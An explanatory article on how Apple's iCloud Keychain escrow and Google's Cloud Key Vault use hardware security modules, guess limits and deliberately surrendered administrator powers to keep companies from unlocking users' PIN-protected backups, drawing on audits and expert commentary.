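# Hardware security modules with destroyed administrator access in encrypted backup escrow

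## How a company can hold a spare key that it cannot use

Encrypted backup escrow is a service in which a company keeps a spare copy of the key to a user's encrypted data, so that the user can recover the data after losing a phone. Apple runs one for saved passwords, Google for phone backups, WhatsApp for message histories and Signal for contacts and settings. Unlike with ordinary cloud storage, each company has tried to make itself unable to use the keys it holds. Its method is self-binding, which means giving up in advance powers over its own machines that an owner would normally keep. This kind of escrow serves the user and opens only to someone who knows the user's secret. Escrow for the state would need hardware that also accepts what Schneier on Security's *Apple's Cloud Key Vault* (2016) describes as an "OK, decrypt" message from the company or a government agency.

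### The lost phone and the short PIN

A phone encrypts its backup with a long random number called the backup key. Walfish (2018), in *Google Cloud Key Vault Service*, puts the reasonable minimum for such a secret at 70 to 80 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities an attacker has to try. Many keys have 128 bits, and an attacker testing a trillion keys per second would need about ten billion billion years to try every possible key of that length.

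People cannot memorise a key like that. In *Technology Preview for secure value recovery*, a post on the Signal messaging service's blog, jlund (2019) wrote out a 128-bit key as twelve ordinary English words and judged even this version largely unrealistic for everyday use. Users could write the words on paper, but they might lose it. They do remember the PIN that they type into their phone every day.

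Encrypting the backup key with the PIN and storing the result on the company's server leaves the key vulnerable to offline guessing. Anyone with a copy of the encrypted record, whether a thief, an employee or the company itself, can try PINs on their own computers with no limit on the number of attempts.

There are a million six-digit PINs. Designers slow down each guess by putting a deliberately slow calculation between the PIN and the key, but the user's own phone has to run the same calculation, which limits how slow it can be. If the calculation takes a tenth of a second, one computer can try every PIN in about 28 hours and will find the right one in 14 hours on average. A hundred computers can try them all in 17 minutes. If the calculation were ten times slower, one computer would need about twelve days to try every PIN, but a hundred computers would still need less than three hours.

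An attacker guessing online must submit every guess to a machine that keeps count. After a fixed number of wrong PINs, called the guess limit, the machine locks the record or destroys it. With a limit of ten, the attacker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a randomly chosen six-digit PIN, no matter how many computers they have.

### The PINs people really choose

Few people choose PINs at random. In *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed*, Markert, Bailey and colleagues (2020) asked 1,220 people to pick a smartphone unlock PIN on a smartphone. Apple's and Google's escrow services normally rely on the phone's unlock code, so the results are relevant to them. The simulated attacker knew nothing about the victims and tried popular PINs first, ranking six-digit PINs by how often they appeared as strings of digits in leaked passwords. The attacker guessed 6.5% of the six-digit PINs within ten tries,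 6,500 times the rate for random PINs. An attacker who knew exactly how popular each PIN was in the sample would have guessed 10.3%.

The longer PINs did not help. Ten guesses found 4.6% of the four-digit PINs, and the difference between the two lengths was not statistically significant. One explanation from Markert and colleagues is that four digits suit dates and other personal numbers, whereas people asked for six have fewer obvious choices and fall back on 123456.

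In *The Same PIN, Just Longer*, Munyendo, Markert and colleagues got a similar 6.0% from participants who were given no particular reason for choosing a six-digit PIN. They also modelled an attacker who already knew the victim's old four-digit PIN, as a partner or colleague might. With ten guesses, this attacker found more than a quarter of the new PINs chosen by participants who were asked to imagine that a new phone required six digits. Nearly half of that group had just added two digits to the end of their old PIN.

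PINs can look even easier to guess in leaked data. FlowingData's *Using the same four-digit PIN as others* (2025) reports an ABC News analysis in which about one in ten people used the same four-digit PIN and five guesses succeeded one time in eight. The experiments are probably the better guide for phones, since PINs chosen specifically for phones turned out stronger than those extracted from leaked passwords.

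Companies can make PINs harder to guess. When Markert and colleagues banned the 2,740 most popular four-digit PINs, ten guesses found none of the 127 PINs that people chose instead, though participants found such a long list annoying. Signal allows letters and symbols in its PIN. But Bailey, Markert and Aviv (2021) surveyed 235 Signal users in *I have no idea what they're trying to accomplish* and found that 44% could not explain what the PIN was for. People in that group mostly chose short numeric PINs.

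A guess limit restricts the company to the same ten guesses per record as everybody else, but the company can still use those ten. If the experimental figure applies, a company that used all ten on each of 100 million records would open about 6.5 million. It would also lock the other 93.5 million, which would be hard to hide.

A patient attacker can avoid the lockout. The counter normally returns to zero when the real user enters the right PIN, so the attacker can make nine guesses, wait for the user to log in, and make nine more. *A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging* (2025), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, Cryptography Engineering, calls this more or less unavoidable but slow, and suggests telling the user's device how many attempts have failed since the last login. A stranger could also use up all ten guesses just to lock the real user out. Services therefore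 usually require an ordinary account login before they accept a PIN, and some add growing delays between attempts.

### Hardware that keeps the count

An ordinary server can count up to ten guesses, but whoever runs it can change the count, or copy the record and guess offline. Connell, Fang and colleagues point out in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* that a provider can easily get around safeguards of this sort. Both the counter and the secret needed to test a guess must therefore be beyond the provider's reach.

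A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and uses them only under rules built into its code. In a typical design, the user's phone encrypts the backup key so that only the HSM can decrypt it, then uploads the encrypted record. The company stores the record but cannot read it. To recover the backup key, the user's new phone sends the HSM encrypted evidence that the user knows the PIN. If the evidence matches, the HSM releases the key in a form that only the new phone can decrypt. If it does not match, the HSM adds one to its count of failed attempts.

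An enclave does a similar job inside a general-purpose processor. It is a protected area whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read, despite controlling everything else on the machine. Enclaves usually come with attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which code the enclave is running. A phone can check this statement remotely before it sends anything. Attestation only identifies the code, so somebody still has to read the code and work out whether it enforces the limit.

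These protections fail if an attacker can reset the count of guesses. One way is rollback, which means returning a device or its stored data to an earlier state. jlund describes a simple version in which an enclave keeps its table of counters on a disk, in encrypted form. The attacker copies the disk, uses up the guesses, puts the old copy back and starts again, without decrypting anything. Ten rounds of ten guesses make 100, enough for the attacker simulated by Markert and colleagues to find 13.3% of six-digit PINs. The count must therefore be stored where nobody can restore an old copy. Google keeps it in the security chip itself, and Signal keeps it in the enclave's working memory, which is never written to disk.

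### Four powers that defeat the limit

Tamper-resistant hardware keeps out strangers, but not necessarily its owner. HSMs come with administrator cards, which are smartcards that authorise changes to the device's code or settings. Usually several cards must be used together. Enclaves have no cards, but the operator decides what software to load and which machines to start. An administrator normally keeps four powers, each for a legitimate reason.

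The first is changing the code, which every operator wants to be able to do because every program has bugs to fix. Cryptography Engineering (2016) lists what a company could do with this ability: make the HSM output the decrypted keys, switch off the counter, or load a program that guesses PINs inside the HSM without any key leaving the device.

Companies usually export an HSM's keys in case the hardware fails. In an escrow service, this makes offline guessing possible again, since anyone with the HSM's private key can open the sealed records elsewhere, where the HSM's counter doesn't limit guesses. An attacker could then find a six-digit PIN within 28 hours. Lawfare makes this point about Apple's system, where the holder of the private key could make unlimited PIN guesses against stored backups.

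Adding a device can also expose the keys. Companies run HSMs in clusters, groups of devices that share the same keys, so that users don't lose their keys if one device burns out. Giving the keys to a new device that runs different code amounts to exporting them. Even a device with the right code is dangerous if the operator can cut it off from the rest, because it then keeps its own count of PIN guesses. In jlund's example, a malicious operator starts 1,000 copies, isolates them from one another and turns ten guesses into 10,000. That is enough to try every four-digit PIN, or to have a one in a hundred chance of guessing a random six-digit PIN. To prevent this, the devices must agree on the new count before any of them answers, and the operator must not be able to instruct them to ignore a missing member.

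The last command resets the counter of wrong PIN guesses. A support desk would like to have it for customers who have mistyped their PIN ten times, but it also lets an administrator keep guessing indefinitely. Even at one guess a second, trying a million PINs takes less than twelve days.

Any one of the four is enough, so a company that gives up only three does little to protect its users. The four also overlap. Someone who can change the code can add an export function or a reset command, so companies have focused mostly on control over code in their designs.

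### Three ways to give the powers up

The most direct way is to load the code, create the keys and then physically destroy the administrator cards, as Apple does, so that nobody can authorise a change again. The company does this in a key ceremony, a scripted and witnessed procedure. A card that somebody copied beforehand would still work, and Cryptography Engineering observed that Apple's procedure relied mostly on people asserting that they had made no copies. Destroying the cards also prevents the company from repairing its own mistakes. If the code has a bug, the only remedy is to wipe the HSMs, with every record that depends on them, and start over.

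A company can instead keep the power to change the code but make any change erase the keys. On Google's chips, the start-up program wipes the stored keys before it installs an update. An administrator can then load any code, but that code cannot recover the keys. Copied cards are no longer a concern, because even a validly authorised update erases the keys. This protection depends on the start-up program performing the wipe every time. Bugs are still hard to fix. Walfish compares an update to throwing the chips away and buying new ones, and says that a critical fix would mean publishing new keys and gradually moving all users to them.

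The third way lets the company write and run new code, as long as the user's device can detect any change before it sends a secret. Signal publishes its code and runs it in attested enclaves. The app carries a list of the versions it will accept and disconnects if the attestation shows anything else. A new version also cannot simply take over the old one's data, because enclaves share data only with enclaves that run identical code. This makes repairs much easier, but the protection depends on outsiders reading the published code and on the app being honest. Connell and colleagues acknowledge that users rely on client software that Signal itself releases. A dishonest app could skip the check or send the PIN somewhere else.

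A company can also divide its powers rather than give them up, by splitting the secret among several servers so that an attacker needs, say, two out of three. This works only if different parties run the servers. XChat, the encrypted messaging service that X introduced in 2025, split keys using software called Juicebox, but X appeared to run all the servers itself. An engineering lead at X then said publicly that the machines were HSMs, though X had published no record of a key ceremony. Nora Trapp, who designed the Juicebox protocol, examined the four servers from outside and concluded that two were certainly ordinary software and that the other two answered too quickly to be real HSMs. Cryptography Engineering acknowledged that her findings did not prove the engineer wrong, but outsiders could not confirm the claim either. The post advised users to assume that, unless they had chosen a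 very strong password, X's administrators could recover their keys.

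## Apple's iCloud Keychain escrow and its destroyed administrator cards

iCloud Keychain copies a user's saved passwords and passkeys (cryptographic keys that some websites accept instead of passwords) between that user's Apple devices. The devices encrypt each item for one another, so Apple's servers pass the data along without being able to read it. A new device normally joins when an old one approves it. Someone who has lost every device has nothing left to approve it with, and for that case Apple keeps an escrow copy.

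Apple (2026) describes the procedure in the January edition of its platform security guide. As Apple's head of security engineering, Krstić (2016) had already explained the hardware in *Behind the Scenes with iOS Security*, a talk at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. He called the hardware Cloud Key Vault, a name Google later gave its own system.

### Sealing the escrow record

On accounts with two-factor authentication, which Apple requires for all new accounts, the device's passcode opens the escrow. Users of older accounts without it choose a separate iCloud security code, which can be six digits, a longer code, or a random code that the device generates and the user keeps.

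At enrolment, the device exports a copy of the keychain and encrypts it with random keys. It bundles these keys into what Apple calls a keybag, then encrypts the keybag with both the passcode and the public key of an HSM cluster to produce the user's escrow record. Only the private key inside the cluster can undo the public-key encryption, so a thief who copies the record from Apple's storage can't test passcode guesses against it. On accounts with two-factor authentication, Apple also stores the keychain in CloudKit, its general cloud database, protected by intermediate keys that a device can recover only with the contents of the escrow record.

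The phone must verify that the public key belongs to one of Apple's HSMs. Krstić addressed this by giving each fleet its own certificate authority, a key used only to sign the public keys of the fleet's clusters. Its private half never leaves the hardware. Apple builds the matching certificate into the operating system, and a phone seals its record only to a cluster that the authority has certified. An intruder on Apple's network therefore can't simply substitute their own public key.

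### Proving the passcode without sending it

To recover the keychain, the user signs in with their Apple Account and password, replies to a text message sent to their registered phone number, and enters the passcode on the new device. The device uses the Secure Remote Password protocol to prove that it knows the passcode without sending it. Katalov (2017) worked out the protocol's details from outside Apple in *Breaking into the iCloud Keychain*, written for the forensic software company ElcomSoft.

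At enrolment, the phone mixes the passcode with random data, turns the result into a large number x, and computes v = gˣ mod N, where g and N are fixed public numbers and N has more than 600 digits. Working back from v to x is infeasible. But anyone holding v and the random data could test a guessed passcode by repeating the calculation and comparing the answers, so v is nearly as sensitive as the passcode. According to Krstić, the phone seals v inside the escrow record, along with the maximum number of failed attempts allowed, and only the HSMs can read it there.

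During recovery, the phone and the HSM each pick a new random number and send the other a value computed from it. The phone combines the value it receives with x, and the HSM does the same with v. They arrive at the same session key only if x and v came from the same passcode, and each then proves to the other that it has the key. Apple's servers relay these messages but can't use them to guess the passcode offline.

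### Five counters and a vote

A cluster consists of five HSMs, all holding the same private key. If each HSM counted guesses separately, an operator who isolated them would get 50 guesses instead of ten.

Apple's solution is a majority vote. In Krstić's example, a record already has four failures. One HSM proposes an update and requests the others' counts. Each replies with its own count, four, and votes yes if it isn't in the middle of another transaction. If a majority agrees and none of them has reached the limit, the proposer sends an instruction to prepare to raise the count to five. The others verify the majority independently and acknowledge. Once they have acknowledged, the proposer sends the final instruction, and each HSM updates its count and confirms.

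Three out of five is enough because any two groups of three must share at least one member. Every majority therefore includes an HSM that took part in the previous one and recorded its result, however an operator rearranges the network. If the operator splits the cluster into a group of three and a group of two, the group of two can do nothing. The service can also keep running after losing two HSMs, since the remaining three are still a majority.

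Users get ten attempts to recover an escrowed keychain. After "several" failures (Apple doesn't give the number), the record locks and the user has to call Apple Support to get more attempts. After the tenth failure, the cluster destroys the record and the escrowed keychain is permanently lost. Apple's staff can lift the earlier lock, but they can't extend the ten-attempt limit because it is in the HSMs' code.

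In Krstić's account, the HSMs "destroy" a record by marking it as terminal and never processing it again. They can't delete the key to one record without losing access to all the others, because a single private key opens every record in the cluster. An attacker who kept a copy of the encrypted file could therefore start guessing if that private key ever leaked.

Katalov also found that, with two-factor authentication, each of a user's devices creates its own escrow record. The HSMs Krstić described count failed attempts separately for each record. Unless Apple also limits attempts across the whole account, an attacker gets twenty guesses at a passcode that someone uses on both a phone and a tablet.

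### The cards and the blender

All these rules are in the HSMs' code. The HSMs run only programs signed with a particular key, and using that key required several administrator cards together. Apple created the cards in a key ceremony when it commissioned the fleet. It sealed them in tamper-evident bags and gave them to three organisations within the company, which kept them in separate safes.

Before the fleet went into production, members of all three organisations met in a secure facility and checked the serial numbers on the bags and cards. They then stated that the people carrying the cards had been present when Apple created them, that nobody had created any others, that the bags had stayed sealed since, and that the cards in the room were the originals.

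Apple then put the administrator cards through a blender. Krstić called this a "physical one-way hash function", after the cryptographic calculations that nobody can reverse. According to a MacSurfer report of the talk, he pulled a visibly used blender from under the podium.

In a final set of statements, the participants attested that every card had been destroyed, that nobody had used the cards to sign any other code that the HSMs would load, and that they knew of no other way to change the code. The second statement is as important as the destruction because a signature remains valid after the card that made it is destroyed, so anyone who had signed a malicious program earlier could still load it later.

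Krstić told the audience that destroying the cards was an extremely unusual step, and that keeping them would have left open the possibility that Apple was breaking its promise to users. Someone asked whether Apple had destroyed them because the FBI had gone to court earlier that year to make the company help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Krstić replied that, as an engineer, he could only answer questions about the presentation.

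According to MacSurfer, any change once the cards are destroyed requires setting up a new fleet of HSMs and sending out a software update that makes users' devices connect to it. Users who still have their phones can move to the new fleet, because the phone holds the keychain and can seal a new record to it. People who have already lost all their devices still depend on the old fleet, because their only copy is sealed to it.

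Apple's guide also says that if anyone tries to alter the firmware or access the private key, the cluster deletes the key, and the escrow records that depend on it can no longer be opened. Apple promises to notify each affected user that their record is lost, and the user can then enrol again. Here too, enrolling again restores protection only for someone who still has a working device.

Apple could use the same route it uses for repairs to bypass this protection. A phone trusts whichever fleet Apple has written into its operating system, and Apple could write in a fleet whose cards it had kept. Phones that installed the update would then seal their new records to hardware that Apple could reprogram. Readers commenting on Cryptography Engineering suggested that a court might order Apple not to shred the next set of cards, or to ship an update that sends the passcode elsewhere as the user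 types it. Destroying the existing cards prevents neither, but it does protect records already sealed to an existing fleet, including those from phones that are lost, broken or switched off and will never receive another update.

### Green's weak point and Bellovin's worry

Matthew Green of Cryptography Engineering thought Apple had to plan for three dangers: someone resetting or guessing the user's iCloud password, an intruder inside Apple's systems, and a government demanding the data. To address all three, Apple built a system more trustworthy than Apple itself. But the HSMs it bought accept custom programs. Green called this probably the biggest weakness of the system, because anyone holding the administrator cards could change the HSMs' rules without breaking any cryptography.

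Green found the ceremony impressive, though not quite foolproof. He was more doubtful about relying on a single combination of hardware and software to guard so many keys, which he called an overly strong assumption. He took some comfort from iCloud Keychain being optional, which let people decide for themselves whether to take the risk.

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, raised the same concern more bluntly in *Does Apple's Cloud Key Vault Answer the Key Escrow Question?* (2016). He thought the blender was simple, elegant and probably reliable, but he worried about the HSMs. They are computers, their code is very hard to get right, and research suggested that they might not deserve their reputation for security. If one had a flaw, Apple might never find out somebody was stealing its users' secrets.

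Such a thief would want the private key, and destroying the cards in a blender does not affect it. Tait (2016) points out in *Apple's Cloud Key Vault and Secure Law Enforcement Access* that the key stays in the HSMs, whose code Apple can no longer change, until Apple decommissions them.

Bellovin didn't think that Apple could have met its requirements with a simpler design, but he questioned the requirements themselves. A defence ministry would rather lose data than let an enemy read it, and could do without remote recovery. Apple sells to consumers, who get very unhappy when they lose their passwords, but it was also trying to keep out national intelligence services. Bellovin hoped that Apple had got it right, but said he wouldn't be even slightly surprised if it hadn't.

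He had also expected bugs in the surrounding software, and one turned up within months. eWeek's *Details of Apple iCloud Keychain Flaw Emerge at Black Hat* (2017) reports that Alex Radocea of Longterm Security found a mistake in how iCloud Keychain implemented its encryption. Radocea told Apple in January 2017, and Apple had fixed it by March. The mistake affected syncing between devices, not the escrow hardware, so Apple could fix it with an ordinary software update.

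Krstić's talk also revived the argument over police access to encrypted phones. Tait (2016), in *Apple at BlackHat*, wrote that Apple had built what privacy advocates called reckless or impossible, a vault for a valuable key that neither hackers nor insiders could misuse. Bellovin raised and rejected the idea of keeping the cards, with one copy in the safe of Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and another in that of the FBI's director, James Comey, because somebody would have to guard them in storage and in use, decide what they could decrypt, and handle requests from other countries. Tait proposed a separate vault, also with unchangeable code, that would release the key to a phone the police had seized and permanently log each request. Green and Bellovin belonged to a group of fifteen specialists who answered Tait twice. Specter (2016), in *Apple's Cloud Key Vault, Exceptional Access, and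 False Equivalences*, argued on the group's behalf that Apple could destroy its access keys because it never needed them again, whereas keys for the police would be in regular use and far more exposed to theft and abuse. Landau (2016), in *Exceptional Access*, added that governments would coerce the vault's technicians or demand a vault of their own.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders know a good deal about the phone's side of the system. The iPhone Wiki's *iCloud Keychain* notes that many components are open source, some apparently by accident, because Apple publishes the source code of its Security framework. In 2017, ElcomSoft wrote software that recovers a keychain from Apple's servers without an Apple device.

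ElcomSoft's work was a fairly demanding test of the system, since its customers would have paid for a way around the passcode, but the company didn't find one. It wrote that its product was not an exploit, needed everything Apple asks of a legitimate user, and could not bypass the security measures or make unlimited guesses. It called the system well designed and found no weak points. But it warned that someone with direct access to the protected data might be able to guess the passcode, and said it was debatable whether Apple or an intelligence agency had such access.

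Apple destroyed the cards to settle that question, but nobody can confirm the answer by connecting to the servers from outside. A phone can check that the fleet's certificate authority signed a cluster's key, but not which code the cluster is running. Krstić listed four kinds of key in the HSMs, used for signing code, authenticating messages between HSMs, certifying clusters and opening records. None of them provides the phone with an attestation of the code. Apple has described the HSM code without publishing it, although it does publish server software for inspection in Private Cloud Compute, its later system for AI requests.

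One of Green's readers asked what would stop Apple from creating a new set of administrator cards on the same HSMs. The answer in Apple's guide is that tampering makes the cluster delete its private key, but only Apple can test this.

Katalov found that the escrow server reports to a logged-in client how many attempts on a record have failed, so a device could in principle warn its owner that somebody has been guessing. But the count comes from Apple's servers, so it would expose an outside attacker more reliably than a dishonest operator.

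No outsider appears to have witnessed Apple's ceremony. Everyone Krstić described as taking part belonged to one of the three Apple organisations, and he mentioned no outside observer, recording or auditor's report. WhatsApp, by contrast, had outsiders audit its ceremony. The 2026 guide covers the destruction of Apple's cards in one sentence, which says they "have been destroyed" but not when, by whom, or for how many fleets.

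Spreading the cards across three organisations makes a secret copy harder, because a quorum would have to involve people with different managers and different safes. It protects much less against an order from the top of the company, because all three organisations report there. Krstić made the commitment publicly, in detail and under his own name, and Apple repeated it in writing ten years later. A lie would damage Apple's reputation if it came out, which is a reason to believe the company, but the same sort of reason applies to any company with a reputation to lose.

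A 2021 dispute shows how hard such questions can be to resolve from outside. SecurityWeek reports that the researcher Muthiyah suspected attackers could bypass the limits on passcode guesses at one of Apple's servers. Apple's engineers said this was impossible, but Muthiyah believed Apple had quietly fixed a vulnerability in the limits after his report. The dispute ended with only the two sides' conflicting accounts. SecurityWeek's report doesn't mention the escrow HSMs, so it isn't evidence against them.

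### Which iCloud data the escrow protects

iCloud Keychain holds more than passwords. Apple uses it to carry the keys to all its end-to-end encrypted iCloud services, meaning those whose data only the user's own devices can decrypt. Someone who loses every device can get these keys back through the escrow. Apple's *iCloud data security overview* lists 15 such categories of data by default and 25 for users who switch on an optional setting called Advanced Data Protection. The January 2026 guide has slightly lower totals, 14 and 23.

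| Data | Who can decrypt it by default | With Advanced Data Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, health data, payment information, Safari history and 11 other categories | The user's devices | The user's devices |
| Device backups, photos, notes, iCloud Drive files and six other categories | The user's devices and Apple | The user's devices |
| Mail, contacts and calendars | The user's devices and Apple | The user's devices and Apple |

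Apple can therefore read most of what people think of as their iCloud data unless they change a setting. Messages are a partial exception. They count as end-to-end encrypted, but if a user has iCloud Backup on without Advanced Data Protection, the backup includes a copy of the message key that Apple can read.

Apple also keeps the keys to this readable data in HSMs, which the guide calls iCloud Hardware Security Modules. Phones upload the keys there, and once a user has signed in, Apple's servers can use them without further input from the user, which is how photos appear on iCloud.com straight after login. These HSMs may be just as hard to break into as the ones behind the keychain escrow, but their rules allow Apple to use the keys. Knowing that a company stores keys in an HSM is therefore not enough to tell whether the company can use them.

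Green ended his 2016 post by wondering why Apple didn't protect photos and documents the same way as passwords. Apple announced Advanced Data Protection in December 2022. When a user turns it on, the phone has the keys deleted from the HSMs that Apple can use, then creates new keys and stores them in the keychain. Apple can still read some information, including the names of the apps in a backup and the dates the user changed a file.

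A correct passcode guess in 2016 would have exposed a person's passwords and credit cards. Today, it could also expose the photos, notes and full device backups of someone who uses Advanced Data Protection. Taking part in the escrow is also less optional than when Green wrote, because devices now sync the keys for end-to-end encrypted services through the keychain system even if the user has chosen not to sync passwords.

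Users can also recover this data without the HSMs. Before switching on Advanced Data Protection, a user must set up either a recovery key, which they keep themselves, or a recovery contact. For a contact, the user's device encrypts a recovery secret with a random 256-bit key, then gives the encrypted packet to the contact and the key to Apple. Unlocking the user's data this way requires both the packet and the key, and the ten-guess limit does not apply. Apple relies on other safeguards instead. Its servers have no access to the contact's identity until a recovery is under way, and if the account is in active use, recovery also requires the security code.

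Recovery keys for Mac hard drives have recently moved from ordinary escrow into the keychain. FileVault, the Mac's disk encryption, gives each user a recovery key in case they forget their password, and Apple used to offer to keep it in iCloud. Fleishman points out in *Recovery Key storage transition highlights Apple’s privacy and obscurity* that anyone with the user's Apple Account details and access to the Mac could retrieve that key. In macOS Tahoe, the 2025 version, the key is stored in the Passwords app, which is end-to-end encrypted, and an account login is no longer enough to get it. Apple hasn't explained what happened to the keys it already held, but Fleishman infers that it must have destroyed them and issued new ones.

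## Google's Cloud Key Vault and firmware updates that erase the keys

Google can still install new code on the hardware behind Cloud Key Vault, the escrow service it launched with Android 9 in 2018, whereas Apple destroyed its ability to do this on its own escrow hardware. Each update to Google's hardware erases the keys stored there.

Cloud Key Vault runs on Titan, a security chip that Google designs and uses here as an HSM. Google fits an extra Titan chip to selected servers and loads it with a custom boot loader, which starts the chip and installs updates, and custom firmware, which handles users' keys and counts wrong guesses. Five chips in different data centres form a cluster and share one private key. The figure of five comes from *Android Cloud Backup/Restore* (Hemmel, Meltzer and colleagues, 2018), the report of an audit that Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group.

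### Filling the vault

Each cluster has a public key, and Google publishes a signed list of these keys. The phone checks the signature against a root key in Android, which only an operating system update can change. Google keeps the private half of the root key offline, and several employees must take part in signing with it. Each version of the list has a sequence number, so a server can't present an old list as the latest one.

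Walfish describes how two programs on the phone share the work. Google Play services, Google's closed-source background software, downloads the list and uploads the finished record. The Android framework, part of the operating system, checks the list and handles the PIN, pattern or password that unlocks the phone. A bug in Play services should therefore not expose the PIN, except during a recovery, when Play services displays the screen where the user types the old phone's PIN.

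The framework picks a cluster at random, then waits for the user to unlock the phone. It can use the PIN only at that moment, because the phone doesn't keep a copy outside its secure hardware. The framework creates a random backup key, K, and encrypts it in two layers. The inner layer uses a key derived from a hash of the PIN, and the outer layer uses the cluster's public key. *Insider Attack Resistance in the Android Ecosystem* (Mayrhofer, 2019), a talk by Google's director of Android platform security, writes the result as E_PK(E_pin(K)). Google calls this result a vault. K protects a second key, which protects the separate keys that encrypt each app's backup.

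As with Apple's escrow records, a thief can't test PINs against a stolen copy. If a cluster's private key leaked, only the inner layer would protect the copy, and that layer is no stronger than the PIN. Walfish says the protocol supports a deliberately slow hash, which would give someone with a good password some protection even then. In describing the phone's software, the auditors mention only SHA-256, which is so fast that one computer could try all million six-digit PINs in about a second.

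### Opening it with a claim

To recover a backup, the user signs in to their Google Account on a new phone and types the old phone's PIN. The framework creates a temporary key and encrypts both the key and a hash of the PIN under the public key of the old phone's cluster. Google calls the result a recovery claim. The framework ties the claim to a one-time challenge so nobody can record a successful claim and use it again.

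The chip decrypts the vault and the claim, then compares their PIN hashes. If they match, it returns the backup key encrypted under the temporary key. If they don't, it counts a failure, and once the failures reach the limit, it refuses all further claims on that vault.

In Walfish's description, the chip removes both layers of encryption. In the version Hemmel and colleagues describe, the phone uses the PIN to remove the last layer, so the backup key should never appear unencrypted inside the chip.

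Each device has its own vault. Google (2022) explains that after too many wrong guesses at one device's PIN, the user can still recover with another device's PIN. Someone who has a working device can also reset the count of wrong guesses by changing its PIN. Removing the screen lock is riskier, because the old PIN can still work for recovery for up to 64 days.

### Counting to ten outside the chip

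In the version that NCC Group audited, the phone set the limit of ten guesses by writing it into the vault's parameters, and the chip enforced it. Hemmel and colleagues note that someone who compromised Play services could raise the limit to 255. Google promised in a 2022 post that guesses "cannot exceed 10 attempts, even by an internal attack", but unless Google has since added a cap to the firmware, that is true only of vaults sealed by uncompromised phone software.

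The individual counts are stored outside the chip, in storage that Google's administrators control. The chip can detect tampering because each user's count is a leaf at the bottom of a Merkle tree. In the simplest kind, a hash combines each pair of leaves, another hash combines each pair of those hashes, and so on up to a single hash at the top, so altering one count changes every hash above it. To check a count, the chip needs only that leaf and the neighbouring hashes on the way up, about 30 for a billion users. The chips also encrypt the tree with a secret key that the whole cluster shares.

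An attacker could still try a rollback by replacing the entire tree with an older copy, in which all the hashes agree. The chip prevents this with a counter in its own memory that can only go up, which shows whether a tree is out of date.

Neither Walfish nor the auditors explain how five chips in different data centres agree on a count, a problem Apple solved with a majority vote. Walfish promised a fuller description in a later edition of the white paper, but in July 2026 Google's website still had the March 2018 edition, marked as a work in progress. NCC Group examined the firmware and listed no flaw in how the chips agree on the count.

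Phones sometimes replace a vault with a new one containing a new backup key. If each replacement had a new counter, an insider who had collected old vaults could make ten guesses at each. The framework therefore keeps the same counter until the user changes the PIN or Google publishes a new list of clusters. The second exception leaves a small gap because, until Google erases the old cluster, an insider who had kept the old vault could make ten guesses there and ten more at the new cluster.

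Google's ordinary servers also add growing delays between attempts, to stop a hijacker from locking out the real user. An insider who controlled those servers could presumably switch the delays off, but the chip's limit would still apply.

### Why an update empties the chip

All these rules are in the firmware, so Google changed Titan's boot loader to erase the chip's stored data, including the cluster's private key, before it applies any update. Kensinger (2018) announced the service in *Google and Android have your back by protecting your backups* and promised that the firmware "cannot be updated without erasing the contents of the chip".

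Google's phones use a less drastic version of the same idea. Mayrhofer explains that the Pixel 3 doesn't apply new firmware to its security chip until someone enters the phone's PIN. An insider who can sign firmware therefore can't use it to break into a phone, and the owner loses nothing in a genuine update. A chip in a data centre serves a great many people, and Google can't ask them all for their PINs before an update.

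As a result, every repair requires a new cluster and a migration. According to the auditors, an old cluster can stay in "drain mode", serving recoveries but accepting no new vaults, until Google erases it. Anyone who lost their phone before it had moved to the new cluster must recover their backup before the old one is erased. If the bug leaks keys, Google has to choose between leaving a vulnerable cluster running and erasing it before those users have recovered their backups.

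### Signing keys that many developers could use

Titan runs only signed firmware. Google guarded the signing keys less closely than Apple guarded its cards. Hemmel and colleagues found that they were development keys, widely available to Google's developers. The auditors wrote that the update scheme depended on a protected log of firmware updates, which would reveal a rogue one, rather than on keeping the keys secret. Their report doesn't mention the erasure that Walfish and Kensinger describe.

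The two accounts are compatible, because erasure and the log prevent different attacks. Suppose a developer signs malicious firmware and installs it on a working chip. The wipe protects existing vaults, but the developer now has an empty chip running that firmware. If the chip joined a new cluster, and Google put the cluster on its signed list, phones would start sealing vaults to it. Erasure would not prevent this, but the log would if somebody read it and rejected the chip.

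This explanation is an inference, but it fits the details the auditors reported. The key that authenticates the log changes with every update, which would make it hard for new firmware to rewrite earlier entries. The auditors also call the first firmware load crucial to the security of all later ones, which would be true if each log entry relied on the earlier software.

The boot loader is a possible weak point, since an insider might try to replace it with one that skips the wipe. If "any update" in the white paper includes boot loader updates, the old boot loader would erase the keys before the new one took over. Neither document says so explicitly.

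Google had written a program called the prober to check every cluster's firmware logs and public keys every few minutes and raise an alarm if a chip went offline, as it would if somebody stole it. Hemmel and colleagues also relied on the prober to catch anyone who interfered with the chips' exchange of secrets while a cluster was being set up. They praised it as "always-active" in their summary, but reported in their list of findings that Google hadn't deployed it. They rated this a medium risk, the most serious finding still open at the end of the audit.

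### Four weeks at Google

NCC Group carried out its audit from 9 July to 3 August 2018, mostly at Google's campus in Mountain View. It mainly considered an attack by a rogue Google employee who had full administrator rights on the live servers, or physical access to them, and was trying to decrypt a particular user's backup. The auditors treated every component of the plug-in card except the Titan chip as untrustworthy.

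They reported 26 findings and rated two as critical. The first was in the firmware's routine for handling serious errors, which could reveal any part of the chip's memory, including secret keys. The second let an attacker bypass the counter and guess PINs without limit. Google's engineers fixed both during the audit, and NCC Group checked the repairs. Kensinger's announcement mentioned only "some issues", which engineers had corrected quickly.

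Either flaw would have let an attacker with access to the chip defeat the guess limit, however strictly Google controlled updates. Yet the auditors thought highly of the code. Google had kept it small, proved parts of its cryptographic arithmetic correct and written a tool to send the firmware many unexpected commands. Both flaws survived these precautions, which supports Bellovin's warning, made about Apple's vault, that such code is very hard to get right. If the flaws had been found after millions of people had enrolled, Google would have had to migrate them all.

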